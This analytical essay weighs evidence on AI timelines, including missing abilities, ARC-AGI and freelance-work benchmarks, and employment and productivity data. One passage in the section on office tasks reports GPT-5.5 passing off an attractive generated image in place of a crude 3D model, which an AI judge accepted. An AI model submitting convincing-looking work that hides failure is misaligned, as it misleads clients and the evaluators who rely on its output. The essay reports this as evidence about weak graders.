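Narayanan blames slow-moving firms for AI's limited effect on the economy so far. Patel blamed the models in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that big companies had not reorganised around AI because it was very hard to get ordinary human labour out of it, not because their managers were stodgy. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

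Patel's explanation was that models lacked an ability that almost every job needs. If he was right, averages and trends can mislead a forecaster. A model's average score across fifty tests can rise every month while the model still lacks that ability, and AI can't take over those jobs without it. People who hold this view try to name the missing abilities and watch for each one.

People who hold this view disagree about which abilities are missing. Patel names learning on the job. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has focused on solving unfamiliar problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models do not reason reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides recent evidence for Marcus's complaint. It tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch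 AI sets for an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model.

If transformative AI needs several abilities, it can't arrive before the last of them. As an invented example, suppose it needs three that current systems lack, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. When one arrives, the chance doubles to 25%. On this view, further progress on abilities that AI already has doesn't change the forecast.

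### Learning on the job

Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping earlier knowledge. Language models do most of their learning before release. After that, a user's corrections usually affect only the current session, unless someone saves notes from it.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things over many months. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

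Better notes only partly solve this. Patel found that after Claude Code summarised a long session, it often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. By December 2025, AI companies were paying to train models specifically to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such things on their own. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes him on the alternative: "they won't - which means AGI is not imminent". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.

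Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. One technical obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but Sutton considers this "totally curable".

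### How to test for it

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have known how to do the tasks from the start. One solution is to run the same tasks in two ways. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 subtasks. After each subtask the agent gets feedback and can write or revise reusable skills for later. The test compares this agent with one that starts fresh every time:

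gain = score when working in sequence − score when starting fresh

Suppose one agent scores 70% fresh and 72% in sequence, and another scores 40% and 55%. The first agent performs better today, but the second learns better, since it gains 15 points instead of 2. A forecaster who agrees with Patel should track this gain between the fresh and in-sequence scores.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) also used a gain measure, on work ranging from software engineering to forecasting epidemics. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Systems with memory-management software did worse than those that simply kept earlier experience in the text the model reads as it works. As of June, then, adding a memory system had not solved the problem.

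The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to ordinary employment. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five levels. An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

Unreliability alone could produce results much like those, even though they look like a failure to learn. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level would complete all five in about 24% of tasks and clear about 46% of levels overall. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the agents on the later levels with equally capable agents that had not attempted the earlier ones.

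For short timelines, the most relevant experience is in doing AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and measures whether experience from earlier tasks changes where they start on later ones, what they try and how good their final results are.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that, if it came true, would be a stronger sign than any of these test scores. It predicts that an agent will work for customers for a month, with the same underlying model throughout, and by the end will fail at unfamiliar tasks only half as often as it did at the start. If it failed 20% of them at first, it would have to fail only 10% a month later. The model has to stay the same because developers often replace the one inside a product, and a better model would make fewer mistakes even if it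 had learned nothing from the customers.

The forecast is still open, and the publishers will grade it in 2027. It is nearly a signpost, but it doesn't specify who chooses the tasks or what the result would imply for timelines. Customers may also get better at giving instructions during the month, so any improvement might not come from the agent. To separate the two effects, the same customers could also give the final tasks to a fresh copy of the agent.

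### Unfamiliar problems

Novel problem solving means working out a kind of problem that neither training nor instructions have covered. It is hard to test because models have read so much, so test designers have to invent problems and keep some secret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire "*any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can". Efficiency is part of the definition because a system that needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from three still lacks the human ability to learn from few examples.

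ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in the results published on 4 December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but it isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

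| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The setup, or "harness", is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The developer's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

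These details mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with both features turned on in July, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official setup. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing the models. Their software had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan.

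Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the September result to the harness. That seems only half right, because the best score on ARC Prize's own setup rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and early September, so the models must have improved a lot too. Still, anyone who took the July score as a sign that this ability was years away was relying on a number that partly reflected the setup.

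### Mathematics: a signpost passed 28 years early

A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in the field. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. He was more optimistic than most, and gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such a result in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

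In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The first of these results came 21 months after a survey in which researchers had expected to wait about thirty years for it. But nobody had said in advance what it would imply for AI timelines, so people could take it to mean that all the researchers' dates were far too late, or that mathematics needs fewer human abilities than they had thought.

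The survey date was also shaky to begin with. The 2023 survey of AI academics gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at *every* task, seven years before the later survey's date for solving a famous mathematics problem. The wording and the respondents differed, but a machine better than people at everything could surely solve such a problem. A forecaster who had relied on such surveys should therefore trust all their dates less, rather than move each one 28 years earlier.

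Test scores had given some warning. Todd expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. That gap turned out to be small, at least for proofs, which is the main lesson for the missing-abilities view. Models can find arguments that no person had found, so the claim that they only rearrange known solutions is no longer tenable.

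Ord points out that mathematics involves more than proof. People had already posed the famous problems, and Ord sees "very little evidence" so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

The results show much less about learning over time. A problem like Navier–Stokes comes with a complete statement, and the model can draw on its training and on what it works out during the attempt. Keeping track of its work for 88 hours is impressive, but the model doesn't have to use what it learned from one problem to do better on the next. An editor who has worked with the same person for six months is useful because they have learned from the earlier work.

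### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

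One reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Another was spending at OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But he wrote most about mathematics, which he treats as a preview of AI research.

Patel argues that Ord's objection matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without new theory, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which changes make a model better and can find out by running experiments. Patel thinks much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, which is what current models do best. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an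 AI researcher at Anthropic, had explained to him how people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

Critics replied that the hard part is defining what to measure. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A separate dispute is how far success on such checkable measures carries over to work without quick feedback.

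Patel did not conclude that models had acquired the ability he used to wait for. He still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He also says people master unfamiliar video games much faster than models do. This is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, although those games are small and the scores are based on the number of moves, not time spent thinking. A long commercial game played in real time would test his claim better.

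He changed the order in which he expects things to happen. He used to think that AI had to learn on the job before it could transform much. Now he expects AI to automate AI research without that ability, and the faster research to produce it afterwards. One of the people behind *AI 2027* had argued in a comment on his 2025 essay that innovations that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would instead arrive within a year of automated research.

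In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of November's updates, people were "fixing their failure to update previously". This criticism partly applies to Patel, since the AI companies had reported rapid internal progress before METR did, but the mathematics results were only weeks old.

His new view also changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose there is an even chance that AI automates AI research by 2029. If it does, each of the three missing abilities has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 36.5% instead of 12.5%, because they tend to arrive together. Most of the difference between Patel's old and new views is about how closely the abilities' arrivals are linked, and hardly any of it is about what today's models can do.

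### Working around a missing ability

When Patel described the choice in December 2025, he left out the possibility that AI could do people's jobs without ever learning on the job as they do.

Greenblatt made this case in a comment on the 2025 essay. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does something similar, but models need far more examples and are worse at judging their own work. Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that companies could overcome with computing power. They could build practice environments, collect more experience than any person gets, and train one model to copy to every customer. He expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best people at learning from little experience. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough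 for Patel's transcripts and clips, but that nobody had yet packaged it as a convenient product.

Whether a workaround counts as a substitute for real learning depends on how much human effort the next workaround takes. If specialists have to build a new practice environment for every role in every firm, AI will spread through the economy slowly, and Patel's original argument mostly holds. If the same method works on a new job with no specialist involved, its difference from real learning hardly matters to a forecaster. The two settings OpenAI turned on for ARC-AGI-3 are general in this way, since preserving a model's reasoning helps with many long tasks. The program-writing method of Zeng and colleagues suits games with fixed rules and may not transfer as well to office work.

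Whether a missing ability matters also depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder has to work at only one company, which can afford almost any amount of special training. Even the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI allows three months of preparation with a large company's resources. A forecaster waiting for human-like learning could therefore see AI reach both milestones first.

### A list that can grow

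Someone can always name another ability that AI lacks. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC Prize openly replaces its tests as models improve, to measure whatever gap remains. That makes sense for research, but someone who cites each new version to justify a long timeline may be changing the standard whenever AI meets it.

If the abilities arrive independently, adding a fourth halves the chance of having them all by 2030, from 12.5% to about 6%, so a sceptic can cancel the effect of one success by thinking of one new requirement. If automated research would deliver most of the abilities together, adding a fourth reduces the chance only from 36.5% to about 33%, so lengthening the list doesn't help the sceptic's case much.

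Some additions to the lists of missing abilities are still reasonable. AI has passed two of the items that looked hardest, unfamiliar puzzles and famous open problems, yet most jobs have not changed much, which suggests that the original lists were incomplete. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, so finding another gap is weak evidence that it will last for years. In his 2025 essay, Patel at least named the ability, learning on the job, and a date in advance. Anyone who holds the same view now could check whether their forecast depends on that ability by asking whether they would shorten it if an agent halved its failure rate after a month with a customer.

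## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work?

Most of the evidence for short timelines comes from checkable tasks, whose results someone can verify quickly and clearly. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. Ordinary work is often harder to check. A manager who asks for a research plan may not know for months whether it was any good.

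Hardly anyone disputes that AI is better at checkable tasks, but people disagree about whether that skill will spread to ordinary work. Those who trust task measures expect it to, perhaps after a delay. Others expect a lasting gap wherever goals are vague and feedback is slow. If the second group is right, AI could master year-long programming projects and still be a poor choice to run a department.

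### Why checkable tasks come first

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes at a task. A test suite can score millions of attempts with almost no effort. Scoring a research plan takes an expert's time, and the expert may be wrong. Waiting to see how the research turns out would take far too long.

Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

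Checkability also helps while the model is working. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, spring 2026), Greenblatt explains how this happens in software engineering (SWE). The AI writes a set of tests, then changes its program and reruns the tests until they pass. It makes plenty of mistakes, but the tests catch many of them, so mistakes usually delay the project rather than ruin it. A model writing a strategy paper has no comparable way to detect an early mistake.

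Greenblatt suspects this second advantage matters more than the first. If developers can score a task in training but the AI can't easily check its own work, the AI does only a little better than on vague tasks.

### Greenblatt's three horizons

Greenblatt estimated how much a model's 50% time horizon depends on the kind of task. The last column below applies his ratios to Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours that March.

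| Kind of task | Horizon compared with METR's suite | For a 12-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| Large software tasks that are cheap to check and need no new ideas | About 20 times longer | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
| METR's suite | The same | 12 hours |
| Typical tasks inside AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 hours |

He had expected the first ratio to be about 4, and he thought even a ratio well over 100 was plausible. These are rough judgements from a small number of projects. In two of them, he gave AI agents software tasks that would take people between 3 and 30 years. After an hour or two of instructions from him, the agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He also set them a hard AI research problem that people had already optimised well. On that problem, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress,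 mostly through small adjustments, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

These results, along with better models than he had expected, led Greenblatt to raise his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. He raised it even though most AI research is not easy to check, because he thinks very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would still greatly speed up a lab.

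Greenblatt thought that, at the rate of progress that spring, AI was at least several years away from matching the research taste of top experts. An Automated Coder probably doesn't need that level of taste, but a Superhuman AI Researcher does by definition. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is too early unless taste improves much faster than Greenblatt saw it improving.

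### METR's judgement tasks

In its November report, METR tested judgement directly, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments may have come from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

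The trend is more encouraging for people who expect skill to carry over to ordinary work. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar must therefore be lower than what METR's staff would use. The test is also demanding, because most people could not design an evaluation that METR would want either.

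A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor, who expects slow change, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the more creative tests.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered.

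When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A better setup explains part of the increase. The new agents could use over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before it was submitted. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. Still, a sixfold rise in less than a year is evidence against a fixed barrier to automating work that is hard to check.

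Results from the index also cast doubt on the idea of a time horizon for ordinary work. A model's success rate on these projects does not fall, and may even rise slightly, as the projects take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. If the time a project takes people does not predict how hard it is for AI, a forecaster can't say that AI will do week-long freelance projects once its horizon reaches a week.

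The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It set the AI judge's standard to match people's verdicts on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones.

| Model | Success rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and current AI models are bad at using 3D software. A developer who used such a judge to score outputs in reinforcement learning would be rewarding convincing fakes. But the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking relative progress.

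Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee. All the outputs would still have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that involved judgement or picking up a style from examples.

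GPT-6 Astra showed poor research judgement in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that they could not give an answer in 22% of runs, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. No test had failed, so nothing prompted it to recheck its work.

A score of 65% can reflect a lot of progress or very little, because the remaining requirements may be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over tasks one at a time, as models reach the full standard for each. This has already happened with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try, and Epoch AI dropped that task from the test. The stronger models that Hong tested in November still did not meet the employee standard.

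In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks) and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

Checkability does not explain every result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a newer rival to GDPval with 206 tasks in 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make something impressive for readers. He rated the resulting video, which no program could have scored, at about the level of a human expert, but he also finds that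 the model falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

The tasks that matter most for an Automated Coder are the ones AI companies need done. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures it published in November were less favorable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

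The two announcements are compatible, because an intern that can do some three-day tasks may still fail half of the three-hour ones. But the 46% figure suggests a 50% horizon of only two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap is huge and growing. He estimates that METR's trend would predict a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, implying real horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

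The ratio of 133 is too high as a comparison with METR's measurements, because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours at 80% success from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own figure for the best public models was 27 hours at 50% success. Its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would give about 5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's other comparison, which uses the same models for both measures, gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

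Some of what remains may come from tasks that were impossible as written, an objection Naam lists. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. For a model with true horizons of one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, this would cut the measured 50% horizon to 42 minutes and the measured 80% horizon to under 4 minutes. The 50% figures are therefore safer for comparing company records with METR's suite.

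### Measuring the gap in months

Expressing the gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work as a ratio makes it sound more permanent than it may be. For example, using invented numbers, if horizons on checkable tasks double every four months and a model's horizon on ordinary work is eight times shorter, ordinary work is three doublings, or 12 months, behind. A constant 12-month lag would delay a forecast by only a year. Whether the lag is shrinking, constant or growing matters most, and that depends on how fast horizons on ordinary work grow.

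| Doubling time on ordinary work | Lag now | Lag in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The available figures give two rough estimates of the real lag. Greenblatt's ratios put the horizon on typical company tasks at 4 to 6 hours in March 2026. METR's record reached that level between August and November 2025, so the lag is about 4 to 7 months. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of 2 or 3 hours in October 2026. METR's record reached that level between April and August 2025, so the lag would be 14 to 18 months.

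Taken literally, the two estimates imply that the lag more than doubled in seven months, which would support Naam. But the first relies on one researcher's impression, and the second on one company's records of different tasks, some of which may be impossible. The Remote Labor Index provides evidence against Naam's view. If the odds of success on it keep rising as they did up to the summer, the best model will pass 50% in early 2027, only a few months after METR's horizon on checkable tasks reached the length of an average project. That projection is also weak evidence, because it relies on two data points with a change of setup between them.

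The evidence so far fits a lag of roughly a year between checkable tasks and ordinary work better than a permanent barrier, because models are improving on nearly every kind of ordinary work that anyone has measured more than once. A forecaster who starts from METR's trend should probably add some months to the date and widen the late side of the distribution in case the lag grows.

Better data could narrow this down within a year. Someone would have to give each new leading model the same set of real tasks, remove the impossible ones, time people on the rest and have experts grade the results. OpenAI's records already come close to this, and a second set of figures on the same tasks in mid-2027 would show whether its agents had kept pace with METR's horizon. If METR's horizon doubles twice in that time and OpenAI's goes from three hours to twelve, the lag is steady. If OpenAI's reaches only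 four or five hours, the lag is growing, and extrapolations from checkable tasks will give dates that are too early.

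## Do employment and productivity statistics count against short timelines?

If AI is learning to do ordinary work, national figures for jobs and output should eventually show it, but so far they hardly do. US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), and productivity (output per hour worked) is growing about as fast as it has on average since 2019.

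Some people take how little employment and productivity statistics have changed as evidence that AI is still far from transformative. Others think these statistics would change little until very late even if timelines were short. Many economists hold views somewhere in between. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects sudden changes in particular jobs, but thinks the economy as a whole will take "years and probably decades" to change, and that recessions will remain the main cause of unemployment.

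### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign of an effect is among people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

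Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

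The firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between them. The intervals below come from their standard errors.

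| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduate jobs may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces work that graduates do, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect, so the true figure could be anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call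 their results early indicators, not causal estimates.

Two later studies had similar results. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that US unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, particularly among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs any faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

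### Why other studies find no effect

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official earnings records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours for people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes for those that had not. A later summary of the paper rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even for heavy users and early-career jobs.

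The newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), still finds no effect on earnings or hours. But most employers in the exposed occupations now have chatbot initiatives, and workers report new tasks such as checking AI's output. According to the University of Chicago's summary, the findings suggest that technology changes the nature of work well before standard labour statistics show it.

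The Yale Budget Lab measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole US labour market, because large-scale automation should shrink the most vulnerable occupations, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. The Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread. The October 2026 update again found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

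These results conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, it would have reduced total employment at these firms by about 1%, before counting anyone who found a different job. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in a tracker of the whole labour market.

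The Danish study also covers an earlier period and compares adopters with non-adopters. If employers throughout an industry hire fewer beginners because they all expect AI to do the work, comparing those employers would show little of the decline. Denmark may also differ from the US. Kaymak and the Yale Budget Lab disagree more directly, since both looked at unemployment across US occupations. Their results may differ because Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI could do in them, while the Yale update, according to EconoTimes, used measures of actual AI use.

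The evidence on new graduates is the hardest to reconcile. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used national survey data for June, July and August and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. These results are compatible with the fall in earnings that the Census paper found, because a graduate who takes a worse job still counts as employed.

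Some firms do seem to be replacing labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the most exposed businesses spent only $0.03 on AI for each dollar they cut from labour spending, though it warns that total demand for workers could still rise. That ratio can't be typical of AI spending. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $131 billion in annualised revenue replaced labour at that rate, it would displace over $4 trillion of labour a year, which would be obvious in employment statistics. Most AI spending must therefore go to something other than replacing staff.

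### Productivity is growing, but not accelerating

US productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Single quarters are very noisy. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), so the other three quarters must have averaged an annualised rate of only about 1.6%.

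In late 2025, Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dated the current acceleration in US productivity growth to the start of 2023 and put average growth since then at 2.7% a year. If AI were the main cause, growth should have picked up further as more people used better models, but growth in the latest year was below that average. The acceleration also began only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any firms had reorganised around it.

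News reports often connect good productivity figures with AI anyway. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the 2025 jump to heavy business investment in AI, but gave no estimate of AI's share. A rough calculation gives a plausible size for AI's contribution. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time for those tasks by a fifth (an invented figure), it saved about 1.1% of working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is just under 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

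An effect of that size would be valuable but very hard to detect. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. This routine revision was half as large as AI's entire plausible contribution.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics may also understate the early effects of a new technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a technology like AI, a firm has to redesign its work, retrain people and sort out its data. This work is an investment, but official statistics record the hours people spend on it while leaving out much of what it produces.

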